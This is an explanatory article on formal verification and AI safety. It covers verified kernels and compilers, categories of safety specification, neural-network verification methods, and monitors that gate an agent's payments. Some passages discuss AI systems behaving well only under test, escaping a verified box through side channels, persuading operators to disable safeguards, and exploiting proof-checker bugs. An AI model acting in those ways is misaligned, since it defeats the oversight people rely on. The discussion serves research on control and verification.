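# Formal verification and AI alignment: which kinds of safety can be specified and proved

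## What does formal verification prove, and what does it need first?

Formal verification means proving, by rules a computer can check, that a system meets a formal specification. It is part of formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to state what a computer system should do and reason about whether it does. Engineers use formal verification where ordinary testing might miss a fault that would do serious harm, such as in operating system cores, compilers, and the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Some AI safety researchers hope the same kind of proof could show that an advanced AI system is safe. Whether it can depends largely on what a proof needs before it can begin.

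A specification states what a system must or must not do. The implementation is the system being checked, usually a program. The proof is a finite argument, built from a small set of accepted logical rules, that the implementation meets the specification in every case the specification covers. Sandrine Blazy, a computer scientist who helped build the verified compiler CompCert, said in an interview with ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that you first write the specification and then prove that the software satisfies it.

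Specifications differ greatly in strength. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist then at the research institute RAND, describes the range in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. The type checker of a language such as Java is at the weak end. It proves that a program never tries, for example, to add a number to a function, and programmers get this guarantee with almost no extra effort. The strong end is full functional correctness, a proof that the code does exactly what a complete specification requires, which takes experts a great deal of effort.

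### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers and specifies that the output must be in order, meaning that the number at any position is no greater than the number at any later position. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification for every possible input. The proof is correct and takes one line, because an empty list has no positions and therefore no pair of positions that could break the rule.

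The programmer can fix this by adding a second condition, that the output must contain each number exactly as many times as the input does. Given the list 3, 1, 3, the program that returns an empty list now fails, because the input contains two 3s and the output contains none. This condition needs careful wording too, because if the programmer had required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, a program that returned 1, 3 would have passed.

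Insertion sort meets both conditions. It takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place in an already ordered list. Each insertion keeps the list ordered and raises the count of the inserted number by one without changing any other count. For an empty input, the program correctly returns an empty list. If the program is correct for every list of n items, these two facts about insertion make it correct for every list of n + 1 items, so it is correct for lists of any length.

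Testing could not establish that, since a tester can try only finitely many lists. But a single test would have exposed the program that returns nothing, because the tester would have seen that nobody wanted that output. A proof shows only that the program meets its written specification, so it does not cover requirements that nobody wrote down. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy notes that a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that refuses every input counts as "verified, although useless". The seL4 project, which maintains an operating-system kernel with a full correctness proof, still tests its verified code to check whether the specification matches what the developers had in mind.

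### Trusting a proof from a stranger

A proof about a real program can run to many thousands of steps, too many for a person to check by eye. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle that checks them mechanically. The user states a theorem, then builds the proof with tactics, commands that carry out or search for groups of steps. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes how this works in Rocq. A tactic may use any method, including calling outside software, because it produces a complete proof in Rocq's basic logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof and rejects it if a faulty tactic has made it invalid.

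The proof's author can therefore be careless, anonymous or a machine. Readers still have to check that the theorem states what they care about and that it doesn't rest on a bad axiom (a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof). Monniaux and Boulmé show that a typo can introduce such an axiom. A programmer who means to declare a natural number below 10, but types 0 by mistake, has asserted that a natural number below zero exists. Rocq can derive any theorem from that contradiction.

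Every other guarantee depends on the verification method being sound, meaning that it never certifies a system that violates the specification. A sound method may still reject a correct program because it cannot prove the program correct. In a proof assistant such as Coq, the kernel that checks proofs is small, but people write it, and it has bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. They think it highly unlikely that such a bug would accidentally let a false theorem into CompCert, a verified C compiler, assuming its designers were not trying to cheat.

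In July 2026 a proof appeared that did exploit such a bug. According to Openwall (2026), a computer security project, a public repository contained a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. Lean (2026) released a corrected kernel on 28 July, three days after the repository appeared. According to the release notes, Nanoda had a different, unrelated bug, and a single proof could exploit both. Proof checking therefore protects very well against an author's mistakes but less well against an author who tries to fool the checker, which matters if the author is an AI system that nobody has reason to trust. A second checker still helps, because the attacker then needs a bug in each.

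### The trusted base

The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that has not been proved correct but must be correct for a verification result to hold. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, also includes the formal models of a system's parts, such as a model of the processor, and any parts without a model, such as the operating system underneath. Lean's runtime, the support code on which Lean programs run, is an example. In April 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a memory error in its code for reading input. A proof about the text of a Lean program would not have ruled out that error.

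A proof applies to a mathematical model of a physical machine, and the model can omit physical effects that matter. A side channel, for example, is a route by which information leaks through a physical effect of computing. Suppose two programs share a processor's cache, a small fast memory. The first program's memory accesses depend on a secret key, and they push some of the second program's data out of the cache. An attacker who controls the second program times its accesses, sees which have slowed down, and infers part of the key. This cannot happen in a mathematical model without a cache or a clock, so a proof that secrets do not leak can be valid for that model even though the machine leaks them.

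seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges exactly this gap: the kernel's confidentiality proof covers leaks through stored data and leaves timing channels out. Researchers can narrow the gap by enlarging the model. *Granite* (2026) proves that a processor design obeys a contract of about 700 lines, which sets out what the processor computes and what it may leak. The processor design itself thereby leaves the trusted base. The contract stays in it, along with models of the memory and the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the tool that writes out the circuit. Some base always remains. Byron Cook of Amazon, Fisher's fellow guest on The Cognitive Revolution, observes that whoever proves a processor correct is still assuming the laws of physics.

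### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects show what verification can achieve at a useful scale. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* what they believe to be the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Their abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. A second, executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements it. The team used Isabelle to prove that the executable specification permits everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification permits everything the executable one can do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes and every request finishes.

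The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 lines, which leaves out the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Klein and colleagues also assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. The proof fills 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Of the 20 person-years, 11 went into the seL4 proof itself and much of the rest into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

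Verification found 144 defects in seL4's C code that use and testing had missed. Student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 before verification began in earnest. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The team has since extended the proofs to machine code and to security properties in some configurations. The project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years, but small defects in every class of unverified code in the same kernel. These are the project's own figures, but careful programming alone is unlikely to explain so sharp a contrast. Klein and colleagues concede that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users expect.

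CompCert is a compiler for the C language. Its specification is that compilation preserves meaning. Leroy writes S for a source program, C for the compiled code and B for a behaviour, by which he means whether the program stops or runs for ever, together with its record of inputs and outputs. For every S, every C and every B that is not an error, the theorem is:

Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B together imply C ⇓ B

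The CompCert correctness proof shows that if the compiler accepts a program and that program behaves in a certain way without going wrong, the compiled code behaves in the same way. Leroy's first account reports 42,000 lines of Coq, 76% of them for the correctness proof, and about 3 person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. The compiler now handles almost all of the 2011 C standard and generates code for four processor families, according to the CompCert project.

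Both teams developed program and proof together, which is a different task from proving a finished program correct. The parts of an ordinary kernel are highly interdependent, and a proof has to account for every dependency. Klein and colleagues designed their kernel to have few dependencies, but the first stage of proof still led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them because of bugs. Leroy wrote the verified parts of CompCert in Coq's own programming language so that he could reason about the program directly. Some algorithms, such as the one that assigns variables to the processor's registers, were too awkward to prove correct. For these, he instead proved the correctness of a small checker that inspects the algorithm's output on every run and stops compilation if it rejects the output.

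The bugs found in CompCert have mostly been in the parts its proof doesn't cover. Researchers who spent six years of processor time on random tests found none of the errors in its middle stages that they had found in every other compiler they tried. Monniaux and Boulmé record a bug in an unproved part, the code that copies blocks of memory, which silently produced wrong machine code on four types of processor. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe the use of CompCert for reactor protection software at Framatome, the French nuclear company. They needed faster memory copying but did not want to add complicated optimisations to unproved code, so they wrote a new, proved version of that step in a variant of the compiler, which made the trusted base smaller.

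### Why people hoped for proofs of alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what its builders and users intend, even in situations they did not foresee. Tests give limited evidence of alignment because they only sample a system's behaviour, and a capable system might behave well under test and differently after release. A proof would cover every situation within its model, including those no tester thought of, and readers would not have to trust its author. In June 2020 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, suggested that proof assistants might help people create AI systems with the kind of provable properties that alignment requires.

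The seL4 and CompCert proofs started from written specifications of what a request to a kernel does and what a line of C means. Nobody has yet written a comparable specification of what it means for an AI system to do as people intend. How much formal verification can prove about alignment depends on whether anyone ever does, and on whether software tools can use the result or only people can read it.

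## What are the three kinds of safety specification?

In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, a programmer who had written small mathematical libraries in Coq, asked whether an expert in formal verification could do much to prevent an AI catastrophe. Such an expert would need to know in advance what safe behaviour is, and then describe it in a specification. Dougherty thought nobody could yet do this for a system able to pursue arbitrary goals, beyond vague demands such as not killing everybody. He saw three ways the search for a specification might turn out:

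- Formally specifiable safety: people will one day write down what safe AI is, in mathematics or philosophy, and then find a version that computers can work with.
- Informally specifiable safety: people will write it down, but no version for computers will follow.
- Nonspecifiable safety: people will never write it down at all.

By "formal" he means reducible to rules for writing and rewriting symbols, which a computer can follow without knowing what the symbols stand for. A philosopher's definition of a good assistant might be precise enough for careful readers to apply it the same way, and still contain no rule that a computer could follow.

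Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, restated the scheme in a June 2021 issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (Shah, 2021). He claimed that formal verification applies only to formally specifiable safety, and that "no one expects" safety to be formally specifiable in practice. His evidence was that even the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group whose mission is to build provably beneficial AI, seemed to have informal proofs in mind.

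That second claim was an impression of the field in 2021, based on one example, and it now looks too strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats specifying behaviour and verifying it as separate research areas. It also includes work on systems "guaranteed to meet their specifications", for example by having software generate programs that tools can verify. Its contributors think this work is worth attempting, but they may not expect all of it to succeed. Progress has been slow. According to *The Missing Layer* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, turning human intentions into specifications a machine can check is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline. The essay also promotes a prototype meant to fill that gap.

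### The line between formal and informal can move

Dougherty was unsure how firmly to separate the first two categories. He did not think he could justify the strong claim that people could make a definition mathematically precise but never, even in principle, bring it within reach of verification tools. He kept the categories apart because, in practice, hardly anyone will formalise a specification if doing so takes ten times as much engineering effort. He thought "intractably-formally specifiable safety" would be a more accurate name for the informal category, but a clumsy one.

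On this reading, a specification can move from the informal category to the formal one without any change in what it requires. Dougherty's post contains an example, in a story set in 2045. Theorists in the story come to understand alignment in about 2035, through a training method called New Optimization. In 2043 someone publishes a complete formal specification of the method, after inventing a new kind of proof assistant to write it. A verification expert could do nothing with the theory during the eight years in between. Taken literally, though, Dougherty's definitions make safety in the story formally specifiable all along, because they concern what people will someday manage to specify. Anyone using the scheme to decide what to work on needs to know which category a specification is in now and what it would take to move it.

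For AI agents (systems that take actions such as running code or making purchases), much of that cost is skilled labour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agents' behaviour, says that writing these rules takes training in formal methods, and that there are far too few experts for all the fields where agents are used. To save labour, the survey suggests that software could infer rules from records of safe and unsafe behaviour, language models could extract them from regulations for experts to check, and specialists could build shared libraries of rules. These are research proposals that might make more kinds of safety practical to specify, but they don't show that this has happened yet.

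Better tools may help less with finding the definition. One commenter on *A brief case for theorems* pointed out that stating a theorem can be most of the work, and that people do this with judgement and ordinary language. A program that translates definitions into Lean needs a definition to translate. Easier translation would therefore shrink the informal category much more than the nonspecifiable one.

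### Four sample properties

The first kind of safety property is formally specifiable. An example is the rule that a program never reads outside its memory: in every run, at every step, any address the program reads lies in a block of memory it holds at that moment. The definition of the programming language or the processor gives each of these terms an exact meaning, so nobody has to be asked what they value. Verification tools already handle rules of this kind, though a program that obeys this one can still do a great deal of harm in other ways.

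The rule that an agent never pays over $100 without approval is also formally specifiable, on one condition. Every payment must pass through a program that records amounts and approvals. The rule then becomes a statement about the order of events in that record:

For every payment p with amount(p) > 100, there is an approval of p by an authorised person at an earlier time.

Engineers write such statements in temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must happen before or after what. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* proposes that a shared library include a similar rule, requiring human approval before any irreversible action. As in the sorting example, careless wording leaves gaps. An agent could pay $60 twice, take out a $20 monthly subscription, or ask another agent to pay. The programmer can close each gap by adding a condition, such as a limit on total spending. It is harder to specify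 that the person who clicked "approve" understood the purchase, because the record contains only the click. If the owner meant informed approval, that part of the rule stays outside the formal specification.

The third property is that a machine pursues only human preferences, about which it is uncertain. It condenses the principles behind the "provably beneficial" AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in his book *Human Compatible*. Mathematically, the machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences a person might have, revises those probabilities as it observes the person's actions, and chooses the action with the best expected result. With five possible sets of preferences and ten possible outcomes, a programmer could write this as a short program and prove theorems about it. For real people, someone would also have to define whose preferences count, what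 to do when they conflict or change, and which bodily movements are choices rather than accidents. Nobody has done so in a form that software can use, so the property is informally specifiable at best. Dougherty found Russell's principles far from mathematically precise, though he thought they might one day be the basis for a formal description of "beneficial".

The last requirement is that a system does not erode people's ability to run their own affairs. The same action can satisfy or violate this requirement. An assistant that does a shopkeeper's accounts may free her to run the shop, or it may leave her unable to tell whether the shop is making money. Whether the assistant violates the requirement depends on what she wants to remain able to do, and the effect may take years to appear. Many systems may also cause the loss together, even if none does noticeable damage alone. A tester could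 measure something narrower, such as whether she can still read a balance sheet after a year, but a system could preserve that skill while she lost control of everything else. For now this property belongs under nonspecifiable safety, but that classification is the least secure of the four because it would be wrong as soon as someone wrote down a good definition.

### One fatal defect or many small harms

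Dougherty observed that people's views about specification tend to vary with how they think AI might cause a disaster. Precise specifications matter most if a single defect could be fatal. If a system makes a million decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the chance that it makes no fatal errors is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If verification cut the error rate to one in a billion, that chance would rise to about 99.9%. Dougherty cites a stricter view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that code should be safe whatever the true value of any unknown quantity, such as how fast a system can improve itself. On that view, a designer who has to choose an acceptable probability of failure has already made a mistake.

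Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a different kind of disaster, in which harm builds up from the average behaviour of many systems whose goals differ slightly from what people want. If each of a million decisions does one unit of harm because the builders gave the system a slightly wrong target, removing a handful of rare errors would barely reduce the total. Every system might meet its specification perfectly and still do harm, because the specification itself is wrong. Dougherty placed people who expect this kind of failure in the nonspecifiable school, and said his own expectations were closer to theirs.

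However, these categories only loosely match the kinds of disaster. A single fatal event could depend on something nobody can specify, such as a system persuading an operator to switch off a safeguard. A harm that accumulates might have an exact limit, as when a regulator caps the total pollution from a hundred factories. A case for verification therefore has to show both that people can write the specification and that one defect would be fatal.

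Dougherty put the burden of proof on those who believe in specification. He asked them to describe a threat whose outcome depends on whether someone certified that a program meets a particular specification. Alternatively, they could search the threats other people describe for specifications that someone is likely to need, and prepare the tools in advance.

He later offered candidates of his own in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. One is to harden infrastructure such as power grids and SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote computers. An AI system that had escaped its developers might then find it harder to seize power. Another is to confine an AI system to a box from which it can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification its overseers wrote. Both candidates require specifications of ordinary software, which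 people know how to write, rather than of human values.

They only partly meet his 2021 challenge. Dougherty describes verification as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and he thinks an arbitrarily capable system could probably still escape a verified box through a side channel. The proofs would make a takeover slower or harder, which is useful, but they might not prevent it.

### Problems with the three categories

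The scheme's categories are predictions about what people will ever write down, so evidence bears on them differently. One adequate formal specification would show that safety is formally specifiable, but no number of failed attempts could show that it is nonspecifiable, because someone might succeed later. Researchers who have failed for decades have reason to be pessimistic, but they cannot know whether the problem is impossible or just unsolved.

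The scheme also runs together what people can state and what a computer can work out. Dougherty's definition of the formal category asks for a "computational description/implementation", as if the two came together. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how far apart they can be. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One of its rules is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. Write B(p, t) for the statement that program p performs the operation within t steps. The whole rule is then:

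p is safe if and only if, for every t, B(p, t) is false.

For any t, the gatekeeper can check B(p, t) by running the program for t steps. But no checking procedure that relies on finite evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Suppose a program first runs some other computation and performs the forbidden operation only if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs for ever. A gatekeeper that approved all safe programs and no unsafe ones could therefore confirm that any endless computation never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

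Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. If a program ever performs the forbidden operation, watching it run will eventually reveal this. He also considers two harder rules: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and the program must eventually answer every request. No procedure can confirm every violation of these two rules either.

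This result limits what a gatekeeper can guarantee about every conceivable program, but much useful verification is still possible. A gatekeeper can refuse any program without a proof, though it will turn away some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty seldom arises except in programs built to cause it. Dougherty argues similarly in his later post that a program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture is bad code that reviewers should reject. The payment rule and the memory rule therefore stay in the formal category, although no tool can determine for every program whether it complies. A specification belongs in that category if tools can use it, even if nobody can find a proof for a given system.

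A specification can also be wrong. In his newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), Dougherty distinguishes two reasons for pessimism. One is the gap between a specification and the physical world, which allows side channels. The other is what he calls elicitation and validation, which is finding out what people want and checking that the specification captures it. The 2021 categories cover neither problem, since they depend only on whether anyone will write a specification down.

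The scheme's largest simplification is to treat safety as one thing. Dougherty acknowledged in the same post that verification might never cover a whole AI system but could still be valuable for parts of it. His example was a city's computer-controlled traffic system, where proving that the lights never all turn green together would be worthwhile even without a general proof of safety. In the comments on Shah's newsletter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who researches software testing, argued that writing safety conditions in code is useful even without proofs, because it clarifies people's thinking and lets a computer search for counterexamples.

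Shah replied that people rarely have such clean conditions for safety. He preferred to have a system learn an approximate model of what is safe, and then test other systems against it. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed that idea but answered that some useful conditions do exist, mostly for how a system is built rather than how it behaves. He gave the example that every number in a given layer of a neural network should be finite. A network that violates this condition is not working as its builders expect, although meeting it does not guarantee safety.

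Shah's doubt is reasonable about how an entire system should behave, and the last two sample properties support it. It is less convincing for narrow rules about what a system may do through a particular interface. An assistant might slowly erode its owner's independence, but engineers can still prove that its payment program won't let it spend more than $100 without her approval. So although Shah is right about safety as a whole, the claim that verification applies only to formally specifiable safety is too restrictive for its parts.

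### Dougherty's two-thirds to three-quarters

Dougherty ended his 2021 post by estimating a probability of between two-thirds and three-quarters that work on preventing AI catastrophe was not a path to impact for an expert in verification tools. He expected mostly disasters of the kind that precise specifications would not prevent, and he doubted that software developers would adopt the tools. His estimate was about careers, not about whether safety can be specified or whether verification will fail. 80,000 Hours had suggested that career the year before, and still calls it potentially promising in *Formal verification expert*, while saying that it has not looked into the field much.

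The following year, in the discussion under *A brief case for theorems*, Dougherty gave a "deeply slim chance" to any strategy that relies on AI systems fully obeying specifications everyone agrees are right. He has still kept working on verification, though he says in his later post that he is not trying to prove an AI system correct. He expects any specification of human morality to have gaps that a powerful system could exploit. In 2026 he was hiring someone with formal methods skills to help secure data centres against the most capable attackers (*AI security via formal methods*, where he posts as Quinn).

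## What can be proved about a neural network once a specification exists?

The payment rule in the last section governs a program that stands between an agent and the bank. Proving something about the neural network inside the agent is harder. A neural network is a program built from layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, most often ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights, and there may be millions of them. The seL4 team could explain the purpose of each line of its C code, but nobody can do that for each weight, so a verifier has to work from the arithmetic.

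The specification that researchers have studied most is local robustness. A network that sorts images into categories is locally robust at an image x if every input within a distance ε of x gets the same label as x:

For every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, label(x′) = label(x).

Here xᵢ is one of the numbers that make up the image. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 of them. If ε lets each number move one step up or down on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are about 3^3072 possible images. That count has more than 1,400 digits, so no tester could try every image.

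Local robustness is also a weak property. A network that labels a photograph x of a cat "lorry" is still robust at x if it labels every nearby image "lorry" too. And the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same cat from the other side, because its pixel values are far from those of x.

### Bounding the output

Verifiers usually turn robustness into a question about a single number y, the score of the right label minus the score of a rival. If y stays above zero for every allowed input, the rival never wins. A network small enough to check by hand shows how a verifier bounds such a number. It has two inputs and two neurons:

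x1 is in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 is in [0.4, 0.6]

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y = h2 − h1

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound at each step. The lowest value of x1 − x2 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the highest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies in [0.3, 0.7]. In the same way, h2 lies in [1.3, 1.7]. The bounds on y are then 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

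These bounds prove that y stays above 0.5, but not that it stays above 0.7, although it does. Both neurons always receive positive numbers, so ReLU changes nothing and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval method bounds each neuron separately and does not use the fact that both receive the same x1. For y to reach 0.6, x1 would have to be 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other. The method is sound, because the true range always lies inside the computed one, but in a deep network the gap between the two ranges can grow at every layer until the bounds are useless.

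Linear bound propagation avoids much of this by carrying formulas in x1 and x2 through the network instead of bare numbers. In the example it finds y = 2·x2 and gets the exact range. It runs into trouble when a neuron's input may be either negative or positive. Suppose x1 ranges over [0.3, 0.7] instead. Then z = x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and ReLU(z) has a bend in the middle. The verifier replaces it with a straight line that never falls below it, here 0.5z + 0.15. Since h1 is at most that line,

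y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.15 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.15 ≥ 0.6.

Intervals would have given only 0.4. The true minimum is 0.7.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately, a technique called branch-and-bound. If x1 is at least x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.8. If x1 is smaller than x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7. Every input falls into one of these two cases, so y is always at least 0.7.

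The verifier can also split the inputs. In the first example, the interval method's lower bound equals twice the lowest x2 minus the width of x1's range. Cutting x1's range in half raises the bound from 0.6 to exactly 0.7, which is not quite enough to show that y is above 0.7. Cutting it into quarters raises the bound to 0.75 in each quarter, which completes the proof. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few of them, but for an image with thousands of inputs, verifiers usually split neurons instead.

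Solver-based methods describe a counterexample, here an allowed x1 and x2 with y ≤ 0.7, as a list of equations and inequalities, then use a general-purpose solver to check whether any numbers satisfy all of them. Each ReLU is either on, so its output equals its input, or off, so its output is zero. A mixed-integer solver represents that choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Satisfiability solvers record which combinations of choices have led to a contradiction, so that they never try them again. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds.

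Both methods can produce as many as 2^n cases from n undecided neurons. Much of the work in a good verifier is therefore choosing which neuron to split next and ruling out large groups of cases at once.

### How large a network can tools handle?

The best public evidence comes from a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch-and-bound, and adds a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), reporting that the property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

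The table shows a sample of what the organisers set. Parameters are the weights and similar learned numbers. The times in the first and last rows are averages calculated from the total time allowed.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions across a whole bounded range of states | About 90 seconds |
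| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about turning advice | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1–150,528 | Local robustness | About 20 minutes |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are more relevant to language models because they share the same kind of architecture, but they are tiny. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. They label only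 about 60% of images correctly in a ten-category task. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as these transformers.

The 94% also depends on which questions people submit. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, settled 1,551 questions, nearly half. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. Proposers also often shrink or simplify networks so that the tools can handle them. In 2025 the winner settled 2,575 questions, but the benchmarks were different, so the increase doesn't measure progress.

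### Trusting the verifier

Most neural network verifiers print a verdict and have no equivalent of a proof assistant's kernel to check it, so the whole tool must be trusted. In 2026 the competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, 58 from nnenum, and one from the winner. Agate, a newcomer, had 955 after a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. A team loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, so teams had little reason to guess. One longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

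Counterexamples are easier to trust, because anyone can run the network on them. But the organisers found in 2025 that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and not on another, because different hardware rounds arithmetic differently. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of wrong answers they counted against the tool SobolBox rose from 55 to 437. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may fail when the network runs with rounded numbers. A designer can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property than the one needed.

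### Sentences, controllers and small transformers

Robustness proofs are awkward to apply to language. An image has obvious neighbours, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, includes a small classifier that recognises when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generated many rewordings of a question and took the smallest box containing the lists for all of them. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box.

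Such a proof covers infinitely many points, most of which correspond to no sentence. A rewording that nobody generated can still fall outside the box. The proof also relies on the model that produces the numbers, without verifying it. The property is narrow too, since even with a perfect classifier, the chatbot might still claim to be human.

Networks that control machines raise a different difficulty because each action changes the next input. Sasaki et al. report on a companion category for these closed-loop systems in another competition, ARCH-COMP 2026. To prove that a car keeps its distance for ten seconds, a verifier must repeatedly carry its bounds through both the network and the equations for how the car moves, and the proof does not cover errors in those equations.

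Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried another approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, what algorithm it has learned. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists. Local robustness, by contrast, covers only inputs close to a given one.

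The obvious way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every list and count the right answers. This is exact, but with 64 possible numbers, each added position multiplies the number of lists by 64, from 4,096 lists of length two to about 17 million of length four. A shorter proof has to use something about how the model works. Suppose the model's attention mechanism, which sets how much each position contributes to the output, picks out the largest number, and later steps copy it to the output. The prover can then bound the error in each of those steps separately, without running most of the lists.

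The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the model, and a more accurate account of its workings gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and ten unexplained parts can each change that lead by up to 0.5. The changes may mostly cancel out, but a proof must allow for all ten reducing the lead, by a total of 5 points, which would erase it. Larger models have many more such parts.

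This method comes closer than the others here to examining why a network behaves as it does, but the theorem is still about accuracy. Explaining how a model finds the largest of four numbers doesn't show how to recognise an intention in a large model. To prove anything about intentions, a prover would first need a definition of intention in terms of weights or activity inside the network.

### Rules for an agent's actions

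A verifier does not need to analyze the network if the specification concerns only the agent's recorded actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* covers methods of this kind. For the $100 payment rule, the program that records payments and approvals can also act as a monitor. When the agent proposes to pay $150, the monitor checks the record for an approval and blocks the payment if there is none.

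We can prove by induction on the length of the record that the rule always holds. An empty record contains no payments, so it obeys the rule. If the record obeys the rule so far, the next entry cannot break it, because the monitor allows a large payment only if the record already contains an approval. The proof does not depend on the agent's weights, so it holds for a model of any size, provided that the monitor's code is correct and the agent has no other way to pay.

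A monitor can enforce rules that forbid something, since it can stop the forbidden step. It can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually pay every invoice, because it can't make the agent pay.

The guarantee holds whatever the agent's goals are, so it gives no information about those goals. Suppose one agent tries to serve its owner and another would steal if it could. If the monitor blocks every theft the second agent could attempt, and that agent learns not to try, the two may leave identical records. They may still behave very differently outside what the monitor covers, such as in their advice about which invoices to approve.

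### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce an output in a forbidden region is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems that have resisted them for decades.

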